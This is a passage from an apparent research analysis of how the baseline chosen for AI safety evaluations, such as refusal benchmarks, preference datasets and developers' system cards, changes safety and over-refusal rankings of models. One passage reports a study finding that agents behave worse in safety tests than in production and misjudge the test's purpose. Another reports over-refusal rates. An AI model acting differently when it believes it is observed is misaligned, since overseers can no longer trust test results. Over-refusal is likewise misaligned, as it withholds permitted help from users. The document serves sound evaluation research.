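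The system prompt is thus part of any baseline. Suppose an evaluator takes Nova Pro's baseline from a study with a strict system prompt and runs the OOD test with a neutral one. The difference in instructions alone could add about 86 points to Nova Pro's gap, while the same mistake would add nothing to Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Using one system prompt for both tests removes this error, but the evaluator still has to choose that prompt. A strict prompt could push the baseline towards saturation, and a neutral one could leave some models close to zero on both tests.

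These rates are somewhat uncertain. For the system-prompt experiment, Weidener and colleagues had to replace two of their three judges, and one replacement failed to classify 58.1% of its answers. They did not count answers without a usable verdict as refusals. Counting them would have raised DeepSeek R1's refusal rate without a system prompt from 15% to about 93%.

RefusalBench also shows how much a ranking can change when the comparison set changes but the system prompt stays the same. Weidener and colleagues score each model by its refusal rate on dangerous prompts minus its refusal rate on harmless ones. Like the generalisation gap, this score is a difference between two rates, but a higher value is better. They calculated it once with the dual-use questions as the dangerous set and once with 15 openly harmful requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked eighth of 19 with the dual-use questions and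 second with the openly harmful requests. GPT-5.4 Mini fell from fifth to sixteenth because it refused 42.1% of the dual-use questions but only 10.7% of the openly harmful requests.

### Over-refusal on OR-Bench and XSTest

An evaluator who reports over-refusal alongside the gap has to choose an over-refusal test, which raises the same problem. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) compares two common tests. OR-Bench has about 80,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a request for help with a website about controversial topics. XSTest has 250 safe prompts built around misleading words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 unsafe counterparts. All the models in the study have open weights.

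| Model | Over-refusal on OR-Bench (%) | Over-refusal on XSTest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | 40.70 | 1.56 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12 | 4.22 |
| Llama 2 7B | 10.38 | 9.78 |
| Teuken 7B | 4.62 | 11.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Among the 22 models in the paper's appendix, Airavata, an Indian model, refuses harmless prompts most often on OR-Bench but ranks 14th on XSTest. Teuken, a European model, ranks ninth on OR-Bench and first on XSTest. Across all 22 models, tau between the two tests is about 0.60. Models that rarely refuse harmless prompts on one test rarely do so on the other, and most of the large changes in rank involve models that refuse more often.

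The XSTest percentages are probably too low. All of them are multiples of 1/450, which suggests that Al Hasan and Biswas divided by all 450 prompts instead of the 250 safe ones. If so, the corrected rates would be 20% for Teuken and 2.8% for Airavata, and the ranking would not change. The judge is a smaller concern here than in tests of harmful answers, because two judge models' over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.990, while their harmful-compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.356.

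SSP-Bench points to a similar split in a panel that includes closed models. Scores on OR-Bench agreed fairly well with the ranking on SSP-Bench's new harmless prompts (tau = 0.596), but the tau for XSTest, −0.163, was not distinguishable from zero. An evaluator who used XSTest to check whether a small gap came from indiscriminate refusal could rule that out for a model that OR-Bench would flag.

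## Public preference datasets as the baseline

Public preference datasets such as HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF were made for training, so an evaluator who wants a baseline that looks like real safety training might use their prompts. AdvBench, AILuminate and SSP-Bench are tests, and outsiders can only guess whether a developer trained on similar prompts.

### How the three datasets came about

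*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected HH-RLHF. Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models and saw two answers at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful answer. In others they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful answer. The conversation then continued from that answer, so these conversations tend to become more harmful as they go on. Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what counted as harmful. On about 320 comparisons, its researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time.

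Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, took opening questions largely from Anthropic's red-teaming conversations and had Alpaca-7B, a small open model, answer them. Crowdworkers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, then ranked the answers to each question separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 61% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful.

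*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduces the third dataset, which was built at the same university. Language models wrote most of its prompts. For each category of harm, the model received safety guidelines and examples and had to write a minor, a moderate and a severe version of a request.

| | HH-RLHF | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Anthropic, 2022 | Peking University, 2023 | Peking University, 2024 |
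| Prompts | Crowdworkers' conversations | 16,851 short questions | 44,600, at least 78% machine-written |
| Comparisons of two answers | About 118,000 for helpfulness and 44,000 from red teaming | 361,903 | 166,800 |
| Harm categories | None | 14 | 19, with three levels of severity |
| Labels from | The workers who wrote the prompts | Over 70 crowdworkers | 28 annotators working with AI |

### Resemblance to real safety data

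All three datasets have a form that developers are known to use. Anthropic's European filing for Claude Opus 5 mentions preference data, and Anthropic itself has trained models on HH-RLHF, which no one can show for AdvBench. Many others have used HH-RLHF too, and *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the dataset, counts more than 200 models trained on it.

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) also chose HH-RLHF prompts as training data that reflect typical safety training. They were studying safety classifiers and found it hard to collect failures that are truly out-of-distribution for existing models, because those models' safety datasets are vast. They therefore trained their own classifiers on a restricted set, so that they knew what was in-distribution.

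However, the newest of the three datasets dates from 2024, and the prompts in the oldest, HH-RLHF, were written to provoke models of early 2022. Later in 2022, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* described how to train a model to be harmless without human labels for harm. This alone does not make HH-RLHF obsolete, because a baseline safe rate uses only the prompts, and new labels do not require new prompts. But all three datasets consist of text questions and conversations, and a model released in 2026 also has to behave safely when it runs code or uses other software. Ji, Hong and colleagues also describe their PKU-SafeRLHF as small compared with the preference datasets of commercial developers.

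The datasets also reflect their makers' ideas of harm. PKU-SafeRLHF has categories for endangering national security and disrupting public order, and BeaverTails has one for controversial topics and politics. Another developer may define harm differently or not train on such topics at all. The three datasets are also not independent, since BeaverTails reuses Anthropic's questions and overlaps substantially with PKU-SafeRLHF. Similar model rankings on two of them are therefore weaker evidence than similar rankings on unrelated datasets.

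### Open models trained on a known mixture

Kumar, Smith and Yadav trained open models on a mixture of HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF and tested them on refusal benchmarks (*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, May 2026). They aimed to improve safety training, but because they knew the training data, they could also measure how far the benchmarks were from it.

Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label each answer in 92,840 pairs as safe or unsafe. Only 10,931 pairs, or 11.8%, had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe, because the preference label marks the safer of two answers and both can be harmful. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe. Kumar and colleagues treat this as a fault in the preference labels, citing a pair in which the rejected answer is a refusal to reveal a senator's home address.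 But many of the safe rejected answers may come from the helpfulness conversations, where both answers are usually harmless.

The models were versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B from which other developers had removed the built-in refusals, so any safe behaviour had to come from the new training. The standard method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. Kumar and colleagues compared it with their method, Staged-Competence, which uses the same loss but presents the pairs from easy to hard. A pair counts as easy if the model's own answer before this training is closer in meaning to the safe answer than to the unsafe one. Training runs in three stages, each starting from the model the previous one produced.

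The table shows their results, averaged over three training runs. Accuracy is the share of 2,185 held-out pairs in which the model gives the safe answer a higher probability than the unsafe one. The other columns show the percentage of harmful answers, which is 100 minus the safe rate.

| Model and method | Accuracy on held-out pairs | AdvBench | SORRY-Bench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, standard DPO | 88.9 | 15.6 | 28.9 | 22.1 |
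| Llama 3, staged | 90.0 | 7.8 | 20.6 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3, standard DPO | 86.1 | 45.9 | 35.2 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3, staged | 88.8 | 9.7 | 18.4 | 11.8 |
| Yi 1.5, standard DPO | 83.6 | 2.1 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| Yi 1.5, staged | 85.3 | 0.3 | 6.6 | 0.8 |

The true percentages are probably a little higher. GPT-4o-mini also judged these answers, and it agreed with human labels on 93% of a sample of 200. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, it passed an answer that people considered unsafe.

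### The two-sample test

Kumar and colleagues used a classifier two-sample test to check that the benchmarks were OOD. The test trains a classifier to predict which of two sets a prompt came from, and it detects a difference between the sets only if the classifier does better than guessing.

They ran equal numbers of training and benchmark prompts through an embedding model, then fitted a logistic regression to predict from the resulting numbers where each prompt came from. They fitted it on four-fifths of the prompts, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every prompt had been in the test portion once. The result is the AUC (area under the curve):

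AUC = P(s(benchmark prompt) > s(training prompt))

Here s is the classifier's score for how likely a prompt is to come from the benchmark, and both prompts are drawn at random. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell the sets apart, and an AUC of 1 means it separates them perfectly.

| Training prompts compared with | AUC, main embedding model | AUC, second embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| Other training prompts (random halves) | 0.503 | 0.512 |
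| HEx-PHI | 0.964 | 0.962 |
| SORRY-Bench | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| AdvBench | 0.998 | 0.995 |

For a model whose safety training consists of this mixture, all three benchmarks are therefore OOD, and AdvBench is the easiest to distinguish from the training data. This is a problem for evaluators of closed models, who commonly use either a refusal benchmark or a preference dataset as the ID set. If the hidden safety data resemble only one of AdvBench and this mixture, the other is OOD. If the developer trained on both kinds of data, each proxy represents only part of the training data.

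The test shows that two sets differ, but it doesn't measure how much the difference affects a language model. A classifier could pick out AdvBench's short commands by their form even if both sets covered the same harms. Random halves of one dataset are also a very strict reference. A useful comparison would be how well a classifier separates the HH-RLHF prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, since both are ID for these models. If that AUC were also about 0.96, the result for HEx-PHI would show little more than that its prompts came from another source.

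### How much the mix of topics explains

Kumar and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini sort all the prompts by type of harm. Seven categories, including malware, fraud and economic harm, each made up less than 5% of the training prompts. Together they made up 14% of the training prompts but 39% of the benchmark prompts. After standard DPO, the models gave harmful answers to 29.7% of benchmark prompts in these seven categories and 16.5% of benchmark prompts in the other categories.

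The difference in topic mix between the training data and the benchmarks explains only a little of the harm on the benchmarks. For standard DPO, weighting each category's harmful rate by its share of the benchmark prompts gives an overall rate of 21.6%. Weighting by its share of the training prompts instead gives 19.2%, only about 2.4 points lower. This calculation holds each category's rate fixed, though more training on malware would presumably lower the rate for malware.

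A category's share of the training data is also a poor guide to how well the models handled it. They gave no harmful answers about child sexual abuse, which made up 0.9% of training prompts. They did worst on prompts that were not clearly harmful, giving harmful answers to 51.8% of them, although this category made up 10.6% of training prompts. How often a topic came up in training seems to matter no more than how obviously harmful the request is.

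The category figures for Staged-Competence are less reliable. They average about 5.6%, which is lower than its average on any of the three benchmarks in the main results, so they probably come from different training runs.

Kumar and colleagues repeated the training on the original releases of the three models, with the companies' safety training intact. After standard DPO, these models gave harmful answers to at most 0.2% of AdvBench prompts, compared with 45.9% for the version of Qwen3 with its refusals removed. The companies' training evidently prepared the models for AdvBench far better than about 7,400 public preference pairs did. The companies may have trained on blunt requests like those in AdvBench, or simply used much more data. Removing the refusals may also have made the models harder to retrain.

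### Measuring a gap with known ID and OOD sets

Although Kumar and colleagues knew both distributions, their results do not give a generalisation gap. The held-out accuracy compares the probabilities of two answers that someone else wrote, while the benchmarks score an answer the model writes itself. Treating the accuracy as a safe rate would give Yi 1.5 a meaningless gap of about −6 points after standard DPO.

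The accuracy also does not predict the benchmark results well. Kumar and colleagues built another 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails, excluding every prompt that matched their first dataset, and trained on 36,293 of them. On the remaining pairs, Qwen3's accuracy was similar with standard DPO (61.0%) and Staged-Competence (62.1%), but its average rate of harmful answers on the benchmarks was 58.5% with standard DPO and 23.2% with Staged-Competence. To measure a real gap, the models would have to answer the held-out prompts themselves, and the same judge would have to score those answers.

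*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) used the same score for in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance, measuring how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to a reference answer. It compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates example answers, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adds a reward model trained on preferences. It also tested best-of-16 sampling, which draws 16 answers from the SFT model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

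One set of models learned to summarise Reddit posts. Their ID test used other posts from the same dataset, and their OOD test used news articles. Another set learned to follow instructions. For their ID test, Kirk and colleagues used the method that had produced the training set to generate new instructions, which the models could not have seen. The first OOD test was AlpacaEval, a collection of prompts from several public datasets. The second was Sequential Instructions, in which each prompt requests several steps.

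RLHF scored higher than SFT on every test, both ID and OOD. The gap between ID and OOD scores clearly favoured RLHF only on Sequential Instructions. It was about the same for all methods on AlpacaEval and fairly similar for summaries. Yet when GPT-4 compared the models' answers directly, RLHF's win rate against SFT was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on the ID test. Two measures of generalisation can therefore give different results even when it is clear which data are ID.

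AlpacaEval contains prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and red-teaming datasets. These prompts were out-of-distribution for Kirk and colleagues' models, which had trained on other instructions, but similar prompts were in-distribution for Kumar and colleagues' models. Within each of Kirk and colleagues' tasks, all the models started from the same pretrained model and used the same prompts, so one in-distribution test worked for all of them. Closed models from different companies don't share a pretrained model or a set of prompts in this way.

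Later work suggests that the training data matter more than the training method. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that SFT matched or exceeded reinforcement learning on decision-making tasks when the training prompts were varied enough and the examples included reasoning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that SFT generalises to OOD problems if the methods needed to solve them were common enough in the training data. Neither paper covers refusals, but if the same holds for safety, an outsider would need to know how varied a developer's safety data are to explain why the developer's model generalises well.

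### Closed models on red-teaming prompts and HarmBench

No published study appears to have ranked closed models on both prompts from one of these preference datasets and a refusal benchmark, then compared the two rankings. Ji, Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on 140 red-teaming prompts, but the other three models they tested were open.

The closest substitute is Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024), the leaderboard used to check SSP-Bench. One of its five tests, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team*, has 995 prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, which are also the main source of BeaverTails. Another gives the models 400 requests from Mazeika and colleagues' HarmBench, without jailbreaks.

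*Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, lists both scores for six models from 2025. Two of them, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1, have open weights. *Stanford's HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), also from the institute, gives the same models' results on AIR-Bench, another refusal benchmark. The table below uses AIR-Bench as the OOD test, and each of the two gaps is a baseline score minus the AIR-Bench score. All scores are percentages.

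| Model | Anthropic red-teaming prompts | HarmBench | AIR-Bench | Gap from red-teaming prompts | Gap from HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99 | 98 | 93 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 92 | 90 | 8 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 65 | 74 | 26 | −9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98 | 66 | 71 | 27 | −5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96 | 47 | 48 | 48 | −1 |
| Grok 4 | 96 | 40 | 40 | 56 | 0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is first on the red-teaming prompts but fourth on HarmBench. The two rankings otherwise agree, except for two ties on the red-teaming prompts. Of the 15 pairs of models, ten are in the same order in both rankings and three are in the opposite order, so tau is 0.47. Gemini leads GPT-5 by one rounded point, so its first place is not secure.

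The two baselines produce very different rankings by gap. The red-teaming prompts are saturated, with only four points between the best and worst model, so ranking by gap gives the same order as ranking by AIR-Bench score alone. With HarmBench as the baseline, GPT-5 falls from first to last, although it has the highest score of the six models on both HarmBench and AIR-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first because it did worse on HarmBench than on AIR-Bench. Tau between the two rankings is −0.2. Rounding could change some middle places in the HarmBench-based ranking, but not the first or last.

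The red-teaming prompts may be easy partly because many of them are mild. Ji, Liu and colleagues had to add context to some opening questions that were too terse or incomplete, and a model is unlikely to give a harmful answer to a vague opening remark. HarmBench may have been unusually hard in this comparison because its 400 requests include the copyright and contextual requests that Golchin and Wetter left out when they found an average safe rate of 89%.

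## Developers' own test sets as the baseline

Only a developer can hold back a random part of its safety training prompts and use them as a true in-distribution test. Developers instead publish scores on their internal tests, usually in the system card or model card for a new model. OpenAI has published scores on two such tests for four models.

### The same four models on two OpenAI tests

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accompanied the release of two open-weight models. OpenAI's standard test asks for content that its policies disallow, such as hate speech or advice on committing crimes. Its recent models had saturated this test, so OpenAI planned to stop publishing it in favour of a newer set, the Production Benchmarks. The newer set contains conversations, many with several turns, that OpenAI described as more representative of production data, meaning what people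 send to its deployed models. In both tests, language models grade the answers, and the score is the share that does not violate OpenAI's policies.

OpenAI lists scores by category. The averages below give equal weight to each of the eight standard categories and each of the 11 production ones.

| Model | Standard test (%) | Place | Production Benchmarks (%) | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.4 | 1 | 88.2 | 1 |
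| GPT-4o | 99.1 | 2 | 81.2 | 4 |
| o4-mini | 98.7 | 3 | 82.6 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.0 | 4 | 84.8 | 2 |

The same model ranks first on both the standard and production versions, but the order of the other three is reversed, so tau is 0. The standard ranking is based on very small score differences. For example, all four models scored 100% on the standard version's violent crime category, while on the production version GPT-4o scored 63.3% and o4-mini 84.5%.

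The card also has a jailbreak test, which can serve as the OOD test for three of the models. OpenAI made it by inserting known jailbreaks into prompts from its refusal tests.

| Model | Jailbreak test (%) | Gap from standard test | Gap from Production Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.6 | 0.8 | −10.4 |
| o4-mini | 98.2 | 0.5 | −15.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.3 | 0.7 | −12.4 |

Both baselines rank o4-mini first and gpt-oss-120b last, although gpt-oss-120b has the highest score on all three tests. With the standard test as the baseline, the models' gaps are too similar to mean much. With the Production Benchmarks, the gaps are large and negative, so the models handled jailbreaks better than conversations based on real use. Jailbreaks are unlikely to be more familiar to the models than the production conversations, and the production conversations are harder.

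### Hard cases and ordinary traffic

OpenAI deliberately built its test set around cases its existing models were not yet handling well, and it says the error rates on it do not represent average production traffic. It has explained this since at least November 2025, when it published its card for GPT-5.1.

Choosing prompts this way lowers the baseline of the models whose failures guided the choice. Suppose models A and B each give unsafe answers to 500 of the same 10,000 harmful conversations, and 200 of these failures are shared. If a developer builds a test from A's 500 failures and both models answer as before, A scores 0% and B scores 60%, although they are equally safe on the full 10,000. If they also score the same on an OOD test, A's gap will look 60 points smaller than B's. A competitor's model would be in B's position on OpenAI's set, so it would tend to get a higher baseline and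 a wider gap.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same effect in a jailbreak test. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than Astra. OpenAI had expected this because attackers designed the prompts to get past earlier models.

OpenAI also estimates how its models behave in ordinary use. For the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), it took recent conversations with GPT-5.4, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last answer in each, and labelled the new answers automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns would violate the harassment policy. On the hard harassment cases in the Production Benchmarks, 17.8% of its answers violated the policy.

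An evaluator cannot turn the first figure into a safe rate, because most turns in ordinary traffic contain no harmful request. If one turn in 100 requested harassing content, and all the violations came from those turns, 0.056% would mean a safe rate of 94.4%. If it was one turn in 1,000, the safe rate would be 44%. An evaluator who simply subtracted 0.056% from 100% and used 99.94% as the baseline would in effect be ranking models by OOD score alone.

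### One model, two cards

OpenAI reported Production Benchmarks results for GPT-5.5 in the model's own system card in April 2026 and again in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) in July. Seven categories kept the same definition, though one was renamed from "violence" to "gore". GPT-5.5's average across the seven fell from 93.8% to 92.2%, while GPT-5.1's was 93.1% in both cards. GPT-5.5 therefore scored higher than GPT-5.1 in April but lower in July.

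OpenAI advises against comparing scores from different cards because policies, graders and datasets change. It also warns that scores for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may vary. The drop could reflect an updated model, a different grader or chance.

The eighth category, hate, shows that both the grader and the category's definition can affect a score. In April, GPT-5.5 scored 86.8%, and OpenAI traced the low figure to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies allow such translations. In July, after OpenAI merged the hate and harassment categories, GPT-5.5 scored 100%. But GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 have the same hate scores in July as before the merger. GPT-5.1 had scored 80.8% on hate and 70.6% on harassment, so its merged score should fall between the two, yet the July card still lists 80.8%. OpenAI probably carried over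 the old figures, in which case that row compares models on two different tests.

Even within a single card, including or excluding one category can change the ranking. The next table leaves out the hate category and averages the July scores first with gore, then without it.

| Model | Seven categories (%) | Place | Without gore (%) | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.6 | 1 | 97.0 | 3 |
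| GPT-5.4 | 95.5 | 2 | 97.6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 93.1 | 3 | 95.3 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.2 | 4 | 95.8 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.2 | 5 | 94.2 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 91.8 | 6 | 97.1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 91.0 | 7 | 96.4 | 4 |

Tau between the two orders is only 0.14. Terra rises from sixth to second because it scored 60% on gore and at least 95% on everything else. Every gore score in the card is a multiple of 1/65, which suggests the category has 65 conversations. If so, the 95% margin of error on Terra's 60% is about 12 points.

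The estimates for ordinary traffic are no easier to compare across cards. When OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through the July card's procedure, it found no significant difference on harassment. Yet the published rates differ more than sixfold, with about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5 in the April card and 8.6 for Sol in the July card. The procedure had changed so much since April that OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5.

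### Anthropic's tests of harmful and harmless requests

Anthropic tests its models on single harmful requests, longer conversations, and, to measure over-refusal, harmless requests about sensitive topics. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. In longer conversations, it did about as well as Mythos 5. An evaluator who used the single requests as the baseline and the longer conversations as the out-of-distribution test would probably find a smaller gap for Mythos 5.1 than for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 would seem to generalise better because it did worse on the single requests, which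 are the easier task.

A gap based on these tests cannot be compared with one from an OpenAI card, because OpenAI's conversations are hard cases from its own products, while Anthropic's baseline here would consist of single requests. Each company also grades against its own rules. For example, OpenAI counts gratuitous gore as a violation, so under a policy that allowed it, the same answers from Terra could score up to 40 points higher in that category.

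The metrics differ too, and OpenAI's has changed over time. It used to measure only whether a model's output was unsafe, but the "safe completion rate" in the GPT-6 Astra card also covers the model's actions. OpenAI runs the Production Benchmarks without its system-level safeguards. Anthropic also tested Mythos 5.1 on its website, claude.ai, where safety instructions in the system prompt improved the results. An OpenAI model without system-level safeguards and a Claude model with those instructions are not tested under comparable conditions, even if both companies call the result a safety score.

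### Production data and safety training data

Production data may be a poor in-distribution baseline, even though developers can train on users' conversations. For its July estimates, OpenAI used only text conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, so it could have trained on conversations from the same pool. But ordinary conversations include few harmful requests, and developers also write or generate prompts specifically for safety training. A sample of production traffic shows the requests a model will receive after release, which may be very different from those it was trained on.

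One of the jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra comes much closer to a true ID baseline. OpenAI used AI attackers to write a fixed set of prompts on biological, violence and cybersecurity risks. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had not generated any training data. The other half presumably came from attackers that had, so those prompts would match the training data in source as well as topic. If OpenAI kept the test prompts themselves out of training, the score on the prompts from familiar attackers minus the score on those from the new attacker would be a generalisation gap measured from a true ID baseline. The attackers might differ in skill, however, so part of the gap could still come from difficulty. OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that adapt over several turns and were quite different from those used in training. Astra still did better than earlier models, which OpenAI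 calls promising evidence of generalisation.

Developers also change their models in response to their own tests, so a test can influence a model without entering its training data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gives an example from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). After seeing the two models resist jailbreaks less well, OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse.

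Models may also behave differently in tests than in production, even when the situations are similar. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied six models on long tasks in which an AI agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six made the right decision less often in safety tests than in similar production situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test.

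Hsu and Arnesen tested whether these ideas affected behaviour by changing what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the evaluation's true purpose or a false one shifted success rates substantially, in opposite directions. So if an evaluator takes the baseline from production and the OOD score from a test, part of the gap may come from models misjudging the test's purpose. That part will vary between models and could change their ranking.

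### Training on cases like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports an Anthropic experiment in which the researchers knew what they had trained on. They gave older Claude models different kinds of alignment training and measured how often the models misbehaved in a test of fictional dilemmas. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits.

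The fictional dilemmas were in-distribution for the directly trained model but much less like the training data of the model that had learned to give advice. An outsider who saw only the finished models would not know this. Suppose the directly trained model behaves well in 98% of the test dilemmas and 80% of the audit cases, while the advice model behaves well in 99% and 90%.

| Hypothetical model | Test dilemmas (%) | Separate audit (%) | Gap |
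|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on cases like the test | 98 | 80 | 18 |
| Trained to give advice | 99 | 90 | 9 |

If the outsider treated the dilemmas as a neutral OOD test, the models would seem to generalise almost equally well, which would overstate how well the first one generalises. Using the dilemmas as the baseline and the audit as the OOD test gives gaps of 18 and 9 points, which ranks the models correctly. However, only the first gap is a drop from familiar to unfamiliar cases, because both sets are unfamiliar to the second model.

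### Public chat logs

Outsiders who want something like production data can use public chat logs. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains about a million conversations with ChatGPT, from people who agreed to share them in return for free access. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) has a million conversations with 25 models, mostly from a website where visitors compare chatbots.

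Both sets of chat logs have the natural wording that benchmark prompts lack. But people who use a free research demo or visit a website to compare chatbots are probably not typical of ChatGPT's or Claude's customers, and some are testing what they can make a model say. The logs are also old and contain nothing like the long software tasks that agents now carry out. They may also overlap with the OOD test, as Tülu 3's developers found with HarmBench and one such collection.

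Longer conversations raise a further difficulty because a different model wrote the earlier answers. OpenAI's simulations have the same weakness when they add a new model's answer to an older model's conversation. OpenAI's published accuracy check does not measure this effect, because in it GPT-5.5 rewrote the last answers in its own past conversations. Even then, the violation rate typically differed from the original rate by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rare violations. Measuring how well WildChat matches production would require comparing a model's violation rate on the public logs with its rate in real traffic, which only the developer knows.

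An outsider can at least sort the logs by topic and pick out the harmful requests before calculating a safe rate. The result would show how a model treats that group of users. It would be weak evidence about the model's safety training data, for the same reason that OpenAI's own traffic is.

### Evaluators with inside access

Two recent arrangements could let outsiders calculate a true ID score. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information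 and ask for delays.

Employee-like access might include safety training data, but many employees of a large company cannot see every dataset. At OpenAI, access to this data would depend on the scope of each agreement. Even with that access, the evaluator would need prompts that came from the same source as the training data but were kept out of training by the developer, and would have to run the model on them with the same grader and settings as the OOD test.

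The evaluator could then publish the ID score and the gap without releasing any prompts. Readers would have to trust the calculation, but the developer would have little reason to keep two percentages confidential. If the evaluator also published how closely the ID prompts resembled AdvBench, HarmBench and the public preference datasets, outsiders could use that to choose a better proxy for the developer's other models.

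METR is the only organisation in both arrangements, so it is the best placed to compare Anthropic's models with OpenAI's. But it would have two ID sets built under different policies, so a Claude model's drop from one would not be directly comparable with a GPT model's drop from the other. If each company allowed its prompts to be used on a competitor's model, METR could run every model on both sets to see how much the ranking depends on the choice of set.

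## Models with published training data as a check on the proxies

The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI may eventually compare proxies with real safety data. Anyone can already make this comparison for a model whose developer has published its training data. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, both from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, are well-documented examples.

### How a held-out check would work

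The evaluator sets aside a random part of the safety training prompts, removes near-copies of them from the rest, and retrains the model on what remains. Retraining is necessary because the released model was trained on every prompt. The retrained model's safe rate on the prompts set aside is a true ID score. The evaluator also runs the retrained model on AdvBench, HarmBench and any other proxy, using the same judge, and subtracts the ID score from each proxy score. The difference, P − ID, is the proxy error, which can distort a ranking only if it differs between models.

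The check is affordable for a small model. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model used 3.4 billion tokens and between 8 and 64 GPUs. With 2,000 harmful prompts set aside and a safe rate of 97%, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.7 percentage points. Finding enough models with different safety data is harder, but the check needs them because closed models come from companies with different data.

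Nobody appears to have run the full check on Tülu 3 or Olmo 3, but the published scores allow a rough version for Olmo 3.

### Safety data in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

Olmo 3 reuses Tülu 3's safety prompts, which come from three public datasets. CoCoNot contains requests that a model should not simply comply with, including some that are out of scope rather than harmful. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak supply direct harmful requests and adversarial ones, which disguise the harm. The table gives the number of prompts from each, as listed in *Tulu 3* and *Olmo 3*.

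| Dataset | Tülu 3, SFT | Olmo 3 Think 32B, SFT | Olmo 3 Instruct, SFT | Olmo 3 Instruct, preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | 10,983 | 9,549 | 10,957 | 2,203 |
| WildGuardMix | 50,000 | 36,673 | 49,373 | 12,037 |
| WildJailbreak | 50,000 | 40,002 | 49,965 | 12,431 |
| Share of all prompts | 11.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 10.3% |

The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and the Instruct models answer directly. The last training stage for both is reinforcement learning. Its data has no safety category, but the general chat prompts come partly from Tülu 3's training mix and might include a few safety prompts.

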